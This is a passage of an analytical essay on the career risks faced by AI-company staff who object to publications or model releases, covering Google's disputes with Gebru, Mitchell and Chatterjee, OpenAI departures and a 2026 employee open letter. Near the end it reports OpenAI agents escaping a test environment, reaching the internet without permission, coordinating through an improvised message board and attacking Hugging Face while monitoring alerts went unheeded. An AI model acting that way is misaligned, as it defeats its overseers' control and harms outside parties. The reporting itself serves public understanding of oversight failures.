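Widder and colleagues recruited through Twitter, programming forums, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup. They asked for people who had had a concern, so engineers who had never worried about their work had little reason to answer. The researchers accept that they can't say how common any concern is. Their respondents also worked on a wide range of projects, from grocery-store surveillance to drones, so the study is useful for learning what reasons people gave, but not for estimating how many lab researchers would give the same ones.

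### Reviews that reward launches

The fullest account of how promotion affects this kind of work is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, whose job was to find bias and other harms in AI products. Leaders at these companies set launch dates, and product managers controlled the time and money needed to meet them. The companies judged employees on measures such as revenue or monthly users. Ali and colleagues concluded that promotions depended on meeting deadlines and improving those numbers, not on looking into a concern that might stall a product.

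An ethics worker who asked for a delay was therefore often asking a product manager to risk his own promotion. Managers could refuse without being hostile, and one woman remembered no antagonism, only pressure to "get this thing out". A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team against somebody else's launch, because senior people had nothing to gain by doing so.

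The person objecting also had to provide the evidence. James, a doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before.

Timing made a large difference. Ethics staff had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, but teams often consulted them after training a model, shortly before launch. This is harder to fix at a frontier lab because nobody can fully measure what a new model can do until it exists. Much of a safety researcher's most important evidence therefore arrives when her colleagues are least willing to hear it.

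Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed declined to be recorded. The most frightened people are probably missing, which would make the findings too mild. But people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, which would make the findings too harsh, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

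An older study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found that performance reviews often gave people no credit for responsible-AI work. The researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven interviewees did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations, and some risked their own advancement to investigate possible bias in models about to go into use. At a few organisations, interviewees said their employers had begun to reward people for taking risks for the public good. The researchers found participants by asking earlier ones to recommend others, so they probably reached a network of unusually committed people.

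Labs now employ people to work on safety full-time, which has mostly solved the problem volunteers faced. But it is still easier to take credit for a launch than for a warning, and if a researcher's objection delays a launch, her manager may ask the colleagues she held up for feedback on her.

### Objecting in disguise

Some people avoid the career risk of objecting by presenting their ethical concerns as practical ones. Kate, an ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues, said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. A machine-learning researcher told Widder and colleagues that he was worried about bias and surveillance, but had steered his employer away from facial recognition software by arguing that the team was too short-staffed to build it.

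Objecting this way carries little risk, and it worked for him. A safety researcher could do the same by saying that the test results aren't ready when she means that the model shouldn't be released. But that argument works only until the tests are finished. Then she has to find another excuse or reveal her real objection, and she has no record of having warned anyone about the danger. Her colleagues also never see her object openly, so they can't learn from her example that it is safe to do so.

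### Compute, information and a seat in the room

Safety research at a lab needs computing power, engineers' time and access to unreleased models, which only the company can provide. Ethics workers depended on their companies in a similar but milder way. They sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for better data from its own budget. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on; one worker, James, had three bosses in three months.

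Every AI lab has more experiments to run than machines to run them on, so a manager can refuse a request for compute for many legitimate reasons. This makes refusing compute a convenient way to punish a researcher for dissent. The shortage also means that researchers have to stay on good terms with whoever allocates the machines, even if that person has never punished anyone.

Some lab employees have worried that they would lose influence inside the company if they spoke out. For a 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned, Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, that many of the people who shared concerns were weighing whether to go public, and expected that they would probably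 lose their ability to influence key decisions later if they did.

This fear changes the earlier calculation in an odd way. Suppose that the penalty for objecting now would also shut a researcher out of a later decision that matters to her just as much, and that if she kept her seat she would have a chance r of changing that later decision. Leaving aside what she gains from a clear conscience, she objects now only if

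p × b > q × (L + r × b)

With $1.5 million to lose and no later decision to consider, the lone objector speaks up only if b exceeds $3 million. With a later decision to consider, that threshold rises to $7.5 million when r is 0.3. When r is 0.5, no value of b is high enough, because the more she cares about the danger, the more she also minds losing her seat. A very worried researcher can therefore stay silent, just as an unworried one would.

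But if she doesn't expect to be more persuasive next time, r is 0.05 and the threshold rises only to about $3.3 million. Staying quiet to protect one's influence makes sense only for someone who expects to have far more of it later, and it is easy to expect that every year.

Gladstone didn't name the employees or their companies, and Perrigo doesn't say how many worked at labs. Harris also had an interest in the answer, since his company was recommending government action on what it considered serious national security risks. His account is good evidence that some lab employees reasoned this way in early 2024, but it doesn't show how many did.

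### Standing, friendship and mission

Ethics staff seem to have had little standing at some companies. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Several of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their concerns got a hearing because of their seniority, an advantage that a junior researcher with a serious concern would lack.

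Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought that people from marginalised backgrounds came under more pressure when they raised problems. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student, often felt she had to speak up and then had to stay diplomatic when others were openly hostile. The study's 25 interviews are too few to measure such a difference.

Friendly relationships at work can make it easier or harder to raise a concern. Some engineers in the survey by Widder and colleagues said that trust, respect and an open-door policy had made it easier. Others said the opposite, and one explained his difficulty by saying "The boss was a friendly chap". Another said working remotely had helped because he had fewer ties to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. People at AI labs often work long hours together on something they think is historic, and many have friends on the team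 whose launch they would delay by objecting.

A shared mission can help or hurt dissent, depending on what the objection is about. Widder and colleagues sorted engineers' concerns by scope, from a single bug to a feature, a whole product, and the organisation's reason for existing. Narrower concerns were easier to resolve. One engineer's report of a fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes prompted a big investigation, which traced the fault to a data-entry error. Another engineer, at a payday lender, saw no point in raising his concern because it amounted to asking the founders to shut the business.

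A researcher who reports a broken safety test is in much the same position as the crane engineer. If she argues that nobody should yet release a model this capable, she is closer to the payday lender's engineer, though she may at least be able to cite her employer's stated mission. That won't necessarily protect her career. One man who had qualms about how a job-matching service vetted employers cited his organisation's code of ethics when he asked for more money or a pause. He said a director told him that the aid sector was small and that his career in it was pretty much over.

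Some of the harm to dissenters comes before anyone has retaliated or even heard their objection. One engineer was so distressed by what his employer had asked him to do that he threw up in the car park before work. Another felt like an outcast because nobody else in the office had a concern. A third used the staff directory to find colleagues who shared their concern, and started reading and discussion groups with them.

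### Work visas

An employee whose right to live in a country depends on her job could lose her home if she loses the job. One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues described Indian colleagues on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's stay in the United States to employment. He said that if they lose a job, they have to find another very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. He would leave a job only if he already had the next one.

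A good job market protects researchers on visas much less than it protects everyone else. A citizen who is dismissed when hiring is slow can live on her savings while she waits for a better offer, but a visa holder with the same savings may have to leave the country before one comes. Labs recruit internationally, so this probably affects many safety researchers, though it is unclear how many.

### Rivals who are hiring

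Demand for researchers with experience of frontier models should make them more willing to dissent, because a dismissal costs an employee only the difference between what she loses and what her next employer gives her. In the example with the $2.4 million grant, a new grant of the same size from a rival would more than replace the $2.15 million she had yet to earn. But if her old company's shares had tripled, she would still be $4.05 million worse off. Competition for staff may also be why labs have been dropping the vesting cliff, as the phrase "talent war" in the headline of Nusca's article suggests.

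Having scarce skills can also make an employee's objection more likely to succeed. A hospital software worker told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wouldn't put patients at risk with a rushed update. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another engineer thought his resignation had probably doomed a project, since nobody else on it could do the work. But when another turned down a contract on principle, the company hired someone else. A big lab has many people who can test a new model, so a single safety researcher who resigns is unlikely to stop the model's release.

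Demand from rival labs is also of limited help to a researcher who objects to how her lab releases models, because the jobs she can easily get are at labs that release similar ones. An engineer who wanted to stop building war simulations found that his experience mainly interested other firms that built them. Because the field is small, a researcher's next interviewer may also know the person she annoyed by objecting.

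Good job prospects don't seem to have made software developers especially brave. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo published a survey of 421 developers, conducted by a research firm in 2024. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. Developers in general have less bargaining power than frontier researchers and usually less reason to think that anyone might die.

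### Asking lab employees directly

In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders with concerns, reported from its interviews that many current and former lab employees didn't know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting problems. One person expected that using official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how the channels worked. The group was campaigning at the time for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and chose which remarks to quote, so the interviews show that these fears exist at labs but give little evidence of how common they are.

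An anonymous survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University could provide more evidence. AIWI asked any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to describe what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. The survey was still collecting answers in early June 2026.

The survey's results will need careful interpretation when they come out. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI screens out impostors through its recruitment and with questions that only an insider should be able to answer, but it can't make employees take part. Those who have never thought of objecting have little reason to spend fifteen minutes on a whistleblowing group's survey, and those who fear surveillance may not trust any survey.

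### Dissent that companies tolerate

Some lab employees disagree in public and keep their jobs. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI researcher, publicly criticised the company's use of subpoenas and wrote that he might be risking his career. The following July, The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* still described him as an OpenAI researcher. By then he was the former head of mission alignment, though that change could have many causes. His case shows that a well-known employee could criticise the company's legal tactics and stay for at least nine months. It doesn't show what would happen to a junior employee who criticised a launch, and Achiam's mention of the risk suggests that he didn't take tolerance for granted.

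The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is a much larger example of employees speaking publicly. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" that work. By July 29 the letter had 1,171 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200. Staff from Mistral, Microsoft and Thinking Machines also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

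*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in the newsletter thezvi, cites an informal count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list of names and divided his count by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

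These shares are of all staff, including recruiters and accountants, so the share among researchers is probably higher. LinkedIn is also a rough guide to who works where.

Signing the letter was one of the safest ways to dissent publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and hoped to contribute to the work, while Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories addressed a government rather than their employers and didn't ask any company to hold back a model, and an engineer could sign without criticising her own team's work.

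The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, and lowest at the company that stayed silent. We would expect this if employees look to their bosses to judge whether signing is safe. But Anthropic may hire more people who worry about these risks, or more of its employees may have passed the letter around. It would help to know whether most people signed before or after they learned that their executives had.

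The letter shows a way to spare employees the risk of organising a collective objection themselves. Two outside non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Signatories could also add personal comments, and some used them to disagree. Achiam wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

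John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. People lack this when each is privately worried and waiting for someone else to speak. An OpenAI researcher who wants four co-signers for an objection to a particular release now has the names of some 350 colleagues to approach, though it is unclear how many of them would sign something that delayed their own product.

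## What happened to researchers who disputed what was published?

Researchers take a bigger risk than the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* when they write a paper that embarrasses their employer or challenge one their employer is proud of. The best-documented cases are from Google, where three researchers lost their jobs between December 2020 and March 2022 after disputes that began with papers.

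### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team of about a dozen people. Gebru was writing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper was about the risks of large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft covered the energy these models use, training data too large for anyone to check for abusive language, research effort that might be better spent elsewhere, and text fluent enough to fool people. Google had invented much of the underlying technology and used one such model in its search engine.

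Gebru gave her account of what followed in an email to an internal mailing list, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. In November, she had about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by the 27th. She could hear the criticisms only when her manager read them aloud from a confidential document, and she couldn't find out who had written them. She answered the criticisms in detail and was again told to retract the paper.

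Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, gave staff a different account. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru replied with conditions for staying, which included being told the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback. If Google refused, she would leave on an agreed date. Dean said that Google accepted her resignation.

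Gebru says that Google fired her. She had asked to discuss an end date for her employment when she returned from holiday, but the company cut off her email before then. Google also reportedly objected to her message to a mailing list, which urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity and look for outside pressure instead.

The two accounts of the notice she gave are compatible, because warning the policy staff about a project is different from submitting a finished paper for review. The complaint about missing research is harder to accept as the whole explanation. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned several efforts to reduce models' size and cost but called them insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.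 Even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors usually fix them by revising the paper.

Timnit Gebru lost her job within days of objecting, whether she resigned or Google dismissed her. The dispute over which happened shows the danger of an ultimatum. An employee who says she will leave unless something changes lets her employer end her employment at once without calling it a punishment.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Timnit Gebru. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," which she co-wrote, came out despite Google's objections, and she later founded a research institute outside the industry.

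### Softer words

That June, according to three employees, Google had added a second layer of review for papers on "sensitive topics". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, describes internal pages on which Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on dozens of subjects. These included China, the oil industry, self-driving cars, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters couldn't establish whether Gebru's paper went through this process.

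Reuters found three papers that Google had asked authors to soften. One was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, the authors wrote that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and no longer mentioned any Google product.

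A second paper played down mistakes by Google Translate. The third showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before Google allowed publication.

One of those authors, Nicholas Carlini, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021. He wrote that company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google technology, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). He called the edits "deeply insidious". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone, and said they had corrected legal terms the authors used inaccurately.

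The dispute over wording mattered even though the main finding came out, because readers of the published paper couldn't have known that the researchers were more worried than they sounded. How worried the researchers are may be the most useful information in a paper about a safety finding.

Objecting had some effect. At a staff meeting that month, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google was also testing a questionnaire to sort papers by risk, and promised that most would need no extra vetting. These changes made the review more predictable but left the company's reviewers in charge.

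### Margaret Mitchell

Mitchell had also worked on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. In December 2020, Mitchell told Reuters that blocking research for reasons unrelated to its quality would be "a serious problem of censorship". After Gebru left, Mitchell publicly blamed racism and sexism at Google.

In January 2021, Margaret Mitchell used software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Timnit Gebru, and Google locked her out of its network. The company said its systems had detected an account copying thousands of files and sharing them with several outside accounts, according to Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021). Google fired her five weeks later. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes the company's statement that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential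 documents and other employees' private data.

Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. At the time of the lockout, her union said it was concerned that Google was retaliating (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). On the day of the dismissal, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff an email in which the head of research admitted that the company should have handled Gebru's case more sensitively.

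Mitchell's explanation of why she moved the files and Google's statement that she moved them could both be true, and it would still be unclear whether her criticism had anything to do with her dismissal. To find out, one would have to know how Google treats employees who copy similar files but haven't criticised the company.

Mitchell's case is only indirectly about publication, because she lost her job after defending an objector, not over the paper itself. But it is relevant to the hope that the second person to speak up gains status and faces less risk than the first. Mitchell may well have gained respect among her colleagues, but she was out of work within three months. Her case also suggests that gathering evidence of retaliation can put an employee in more danger than the original complaint.

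Mitchell said through a lawyer that her name was removed from the paper after an order from Google. The version that appeared online in January listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author.

### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

Gebru wanted to publish a paper that Google wanted to withdraw, while Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, disputed one that Google had already published.

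The paper was about floorplanning, or deciding where to put the components on a computer chip. In April 2020 Google researchers led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, with Dean as the most senior author, reported that in under six hours an AI system could produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. A version appeared in Nature in June 2021, and Google later named the system AlphaChip.

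Chatterjee's team had to judge whether the system was worth selling. According to Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), the team's experiments produced mixed results in the summer of 2020, and it circulated slides reporting that commercial tools were competitive with Google's system. In the slides, the team criticised the earlier comparisons because Google's researchers had tuned their own system for each chip but run the commercial tools on default settings. The team also objected that one of those tools had crashed in more than a third of its runs and the researchers had counted these crashes as wins for Google.

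He first asked for fuller data to be published. He also wanted Google to tell a chip-software company that its tool was competitive, because Google was discussing a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with that company. He came to believe that the omissions amounted to fraud against the company and Google's shareholders.

Chatterjee's team eventually wrote a rebuttal called "Stronger Baselines". In February 2022, a Google committee refused to let the team publish it, and Google fired Chatterjee in March. He says he was fired after he announced that he would take the matter to Pichai and the board. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*, Google confirmed that it had dismissed him "with cause" but wouldn't say what the cause was. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* reported that Goldie said he had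 harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them, and that his lawyer denied it.

Chatterjee sued Google in May 2022. Google argued that the case was only a scientific disagreement about how best to design chips. In a tentative ruling in July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung let the whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims go ahead. He reasoned that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Google had already gotten other claims dismissed. The judge found that Chatterjee had alleged enough to continue, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported since.

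### Was Chatterjee right about the science?

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended their Nature paper in detail. They wrote that the committee had rejected the rebuttal because its experiments didn't support its conclusions, and that a separate Google team had reproduced the original results. Nature opened an investigation in 2023, after outside criticism, and ran a second round of peer review. In September 2024 it published an addendum that upheld the work. Google also used the system's layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips, 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, which it would have had little reason to do if its engineers could draw better ones.

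Goldie and colleagues also quote a Google investigator who recorded that Chatterjee suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". This weakens his strongest accusation, that of fraud, but has little effect on his original complaint that the comparisons were unfair.

Outside researchers have kept testing the system. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), since revised to cover the version Google released in August 2024, compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that improve it. On a test chip with 532 large components, simulated annealing got better results in much less time. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier round of these tests because the testers hadn't pre-trained the system on other chips and had used far less computing power. The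 revised tests used Google's pre-trained version, which answers the first objection, but a result on one chip design can't show which method is better in general.

The evidence favours Google on fraud and is still mixed on how good the system is. An employer could reasonably refuse to publish a rebuttal it thought was wrong, but it is harder to see why the employee who wrote it should lose their job. The harassment allegation therefore matters a great deal. If Goldie's account is accurate, Google may have dismissed Chatterjee for how he treated two colleagues. If it isn't, calling persistent scientific criticism harassment would be a very effective way to silence it. Chatterjee says that Google admitted, in a declaration filed in the lawsuit, that it had disciplined and then dismissed him for raising concerns about fraud. If his description of the filing is accurate, he lost his job at least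 partly because of his accusations, even if his treatment of colleagues also played a part.

Chatterjee questioned whether a published result was true, and nobody claimed that a badly arranged chip would hurt anyone. His case is therefore closely relevant to employees who object to a publication, but less so to those who object on safety grounds. A safety objector might get more sympathy from colleagues, but she would also find it harder to prove her point. The chance that a model does serious harm is much harder to measure than wire lengths and running times, and even with those measurements, chip experts still disagree.

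His position in the hierarchy also made it harder to appeal. By his account, he reported to a director, who reported to a vice-president, who reported to Dean, a co-author of the paper. Only Pichai and the board were above Dean, so any appeal beyond the paper's authors also had to go above the whole research division. Google had a committee for the scientific question, which Goldie and colleagues call independent, but it belonged to the company whose result was in dispute.

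### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the known disputes over publication have mostly ended with people leaving by choice. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He didn't object to limits in principle and had helped write some of OpenAI's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that spring, said in August 2024 that there was a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was fit to publish.

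In December 2025 WIRED reported that members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that at least one of them, Tom Cunningham, did so because he thought the team was becoming an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. Both could be true, since a team can grow while its managers become more selective about which findings they want.

Helen Toner had more formal power than a staff researcher because she sat on OpenAI's board, which could dismiss the chief executive. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that it could hurt the company while US regulators were investigating it. The board removed him in November, citing his lack of candour, so it is unclear how much the paper contributed. He was back within days,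 and Toner left the board. Altman's complaint was understandable because outsiders give special weight to criticism from a company's own director, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any well-informed critic inside a lab.

### Withholding papers to keep a lead

Companies also hold papers back because rivals might learn from them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months for competitive reasons. DeepMind said its teams could still publish. Later that year Meta reportedly added its own review of papers from its research lab, FAIR.

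In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He had been at Google for seven years, four of them after his email about the lawyers. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and said that DeepMind's leaders didn't share this view. He wrote that he had been able to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, so his trust in his team seems not to have extended to the executives above it.

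Carlini is the clearest case of a researcher who objected loudly and kept his job. His strong reputation would have given him plenty of the credit that Hollander described. He also complained about edits to a paper that Google had already agreed to publish, when dismissing another critic would have embarrassed the company. When he later left, he could choose between Anthropic, a possible new non-profit with interested funders, and a university post. He acknowledged that this freedom was a privilege, and that Anthropic had given him assurances about his research that it might not give to others.

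A junior researcher can't count on any of this, and publication rules weaken her position over time. People outside the company learn what she can do from her papers. If her best work stays internal for two years, a rival has less reason to hire her and a university has almost none, so she has more to lose if she is dismissed. A company that delays papers only to protect its products also makes its researchers more dependent on it, which makes it riskier for them to object to anything else.

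Commercial secrecy and safety findings are also hard to separate. A description of how a model's safeguards fail may help other labs fix the same flaw, but it may also help attackers and embarrass the company. A manager who is mainly worried about embarrassment can cite the risk of attacks instead, and the researcher has little chance of proving the real motive.

### Where the disputes turned

Gebru, Mitchell and Chatterjee each lost their job after doing more than writing or criticising a draft. Gebru had issued an ultimatum and sent a message to a large mailing list, Mitchell had copied files, and Chatterjee had alleged fraud and, by his account, threatened to go to the board. In each case Google could cite these actions, or related conduct, and say it wasn't punishing the research itself.

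Gebru and Chatterjee each escalated after a review they couldn't take part in on equal terms went against them. Gebru didn't know who her reviewers were, and Chatterjee's research chief had co-written the paper he disputed. People who get no satisfactory answer from the normal process tend to give up or try something riskier, and employers end up dismissing the second group. One can read these cases as evidence that Google tolerated disagreement and punished misconduct, but a better process might have prevented some of the conduct it objected to, though probably not all.

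### Why the bad endings are the ones we hear about

The public learns about these disputes from resignations, lawsuits and leaks, so it doesn't hear about an objection that was settled by revising a paragraph. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her co-authors before this one, and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Some of those must have involved disputes that were settled and forgotten. Even Carlini, who was unusually open, kept the details of his internal complaints private.

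Selective press coverage can make objecting look much riskier than it is. In a hypothetical case, 200 researchers dispute a publication decision and six lose their jobs. The press reports five of those six cases, but only five of the other 194. Half of the publicly known objectors therefore lost their jobs, compared with 3% of all objectors. A colleague who estimated her own risk from the news would overestimate it by a factor of more than 16.

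But smaller penalties are underreported, which has the opposite effect. Newspapers don't cover a mediocre performance review or a paper that a researcher decided not to write. When Bender gave MIT Technology Review the draft of "Stochastic Parrots", she asked it not to name her Google co-authors for fear of repercussions. She pointed out that she could speak freely herself because she had tenure.

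## What happened to staff who objected to model releases?

Outsiders can examine a dispute over a paper by comparing the researcher's draft with the published version, but an objection to a model release may leave only a few emails.

Few of the known objectors asked their company to cancel a particular model. Some wanted closer monitoring before a launch, one opposed a planned ChatGPT feature, and others thought their company had the wrong priorities.

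### Warnings that lost to the schedule

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no new security measures, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report of September 29.

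That July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The two employees had wanted someone to watch for trouble during this kind of testing, though nobody has shown that closer monitoring would have prevented the attack.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later accepted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call staff may have misjudged the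 danger, and there is no evidence that they knew about the executives' emails. But employees who have learned that the release date comes first will probably be slower to stop a test.

The two employees made a modest request for better monitoring, and the executives responded by citing the release date. As far as the Times report shows, the employees didn't ask OpenAI to cancel anything. A boss can take a safety researcher's suggestion as a request for a delay even when she means it as an improvement.

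The report mentions no penalty for either of them. Both apparently still worked at OpenAI in late September, and they spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss sensitive matters. They may have faced little risk in writing to the executives (a low q, in the terms used earlier) and had almost no chance of changing the decision (a p close to zero). Employees who watched this would have learned that objecting was pointless, even if they also learned it was safe.

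Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so it isn't neutral, but its reporters saw the messages. It relies more heavily on the employees' own account for its wider claim that staff raised concerns about testing for months and that the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

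Security researchers outside OpenAI got a similar reception at first. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote back that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. He told the Times that his team's report stalled in OpenAI's reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded well.

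Hacktron could annoy Stuckey without much risk because he didn't decide its researchers' pay. An employee who annoys him can't count on an apology and may have to work with him for years. Wardle's experience also suggests that a formal channel can fail someone with no friends in the right department.

In spring 2024, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests on GPT-4o, which the company's leaders wanted to launch in May. The tests were meant to prevent catastrophic harm, but before they began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party celebrating the model, according to the Sun Journal. It is unclear whether anyone on the team formally objected. Anyone who did would have been asking executives to move a date they had chosen, when colleagues were already expecting the party.

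### Years of warnings about security

Other OpenAI staff complained for years that outsiders could easily steal the company's technology. Five people told Reuters that employees had raised this with top executives and the board, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to the Reuters report, which NDTV published in November 2026.

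They complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company also hadn't regularly checked the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the sandboxes, and the company didn't always check the changes for security problems.

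OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain the models' weights, and that the company now reviews its internal tools regularly. The last point is consistent with the employees' complaint, since OpenAI could be reviewing its tools now without having done so before.

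These employees may eventually have got much of what they wanted. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. This was a month after the Hugging Face breach, which probably did more to persuade executives than another memo would have. Earlier warnings could still have helped by giving the engineers a list of weaknesses to start with. It's hard to say whether such an objection failed or took four years to work, and the difference may not matter much to an employee who has left by then.

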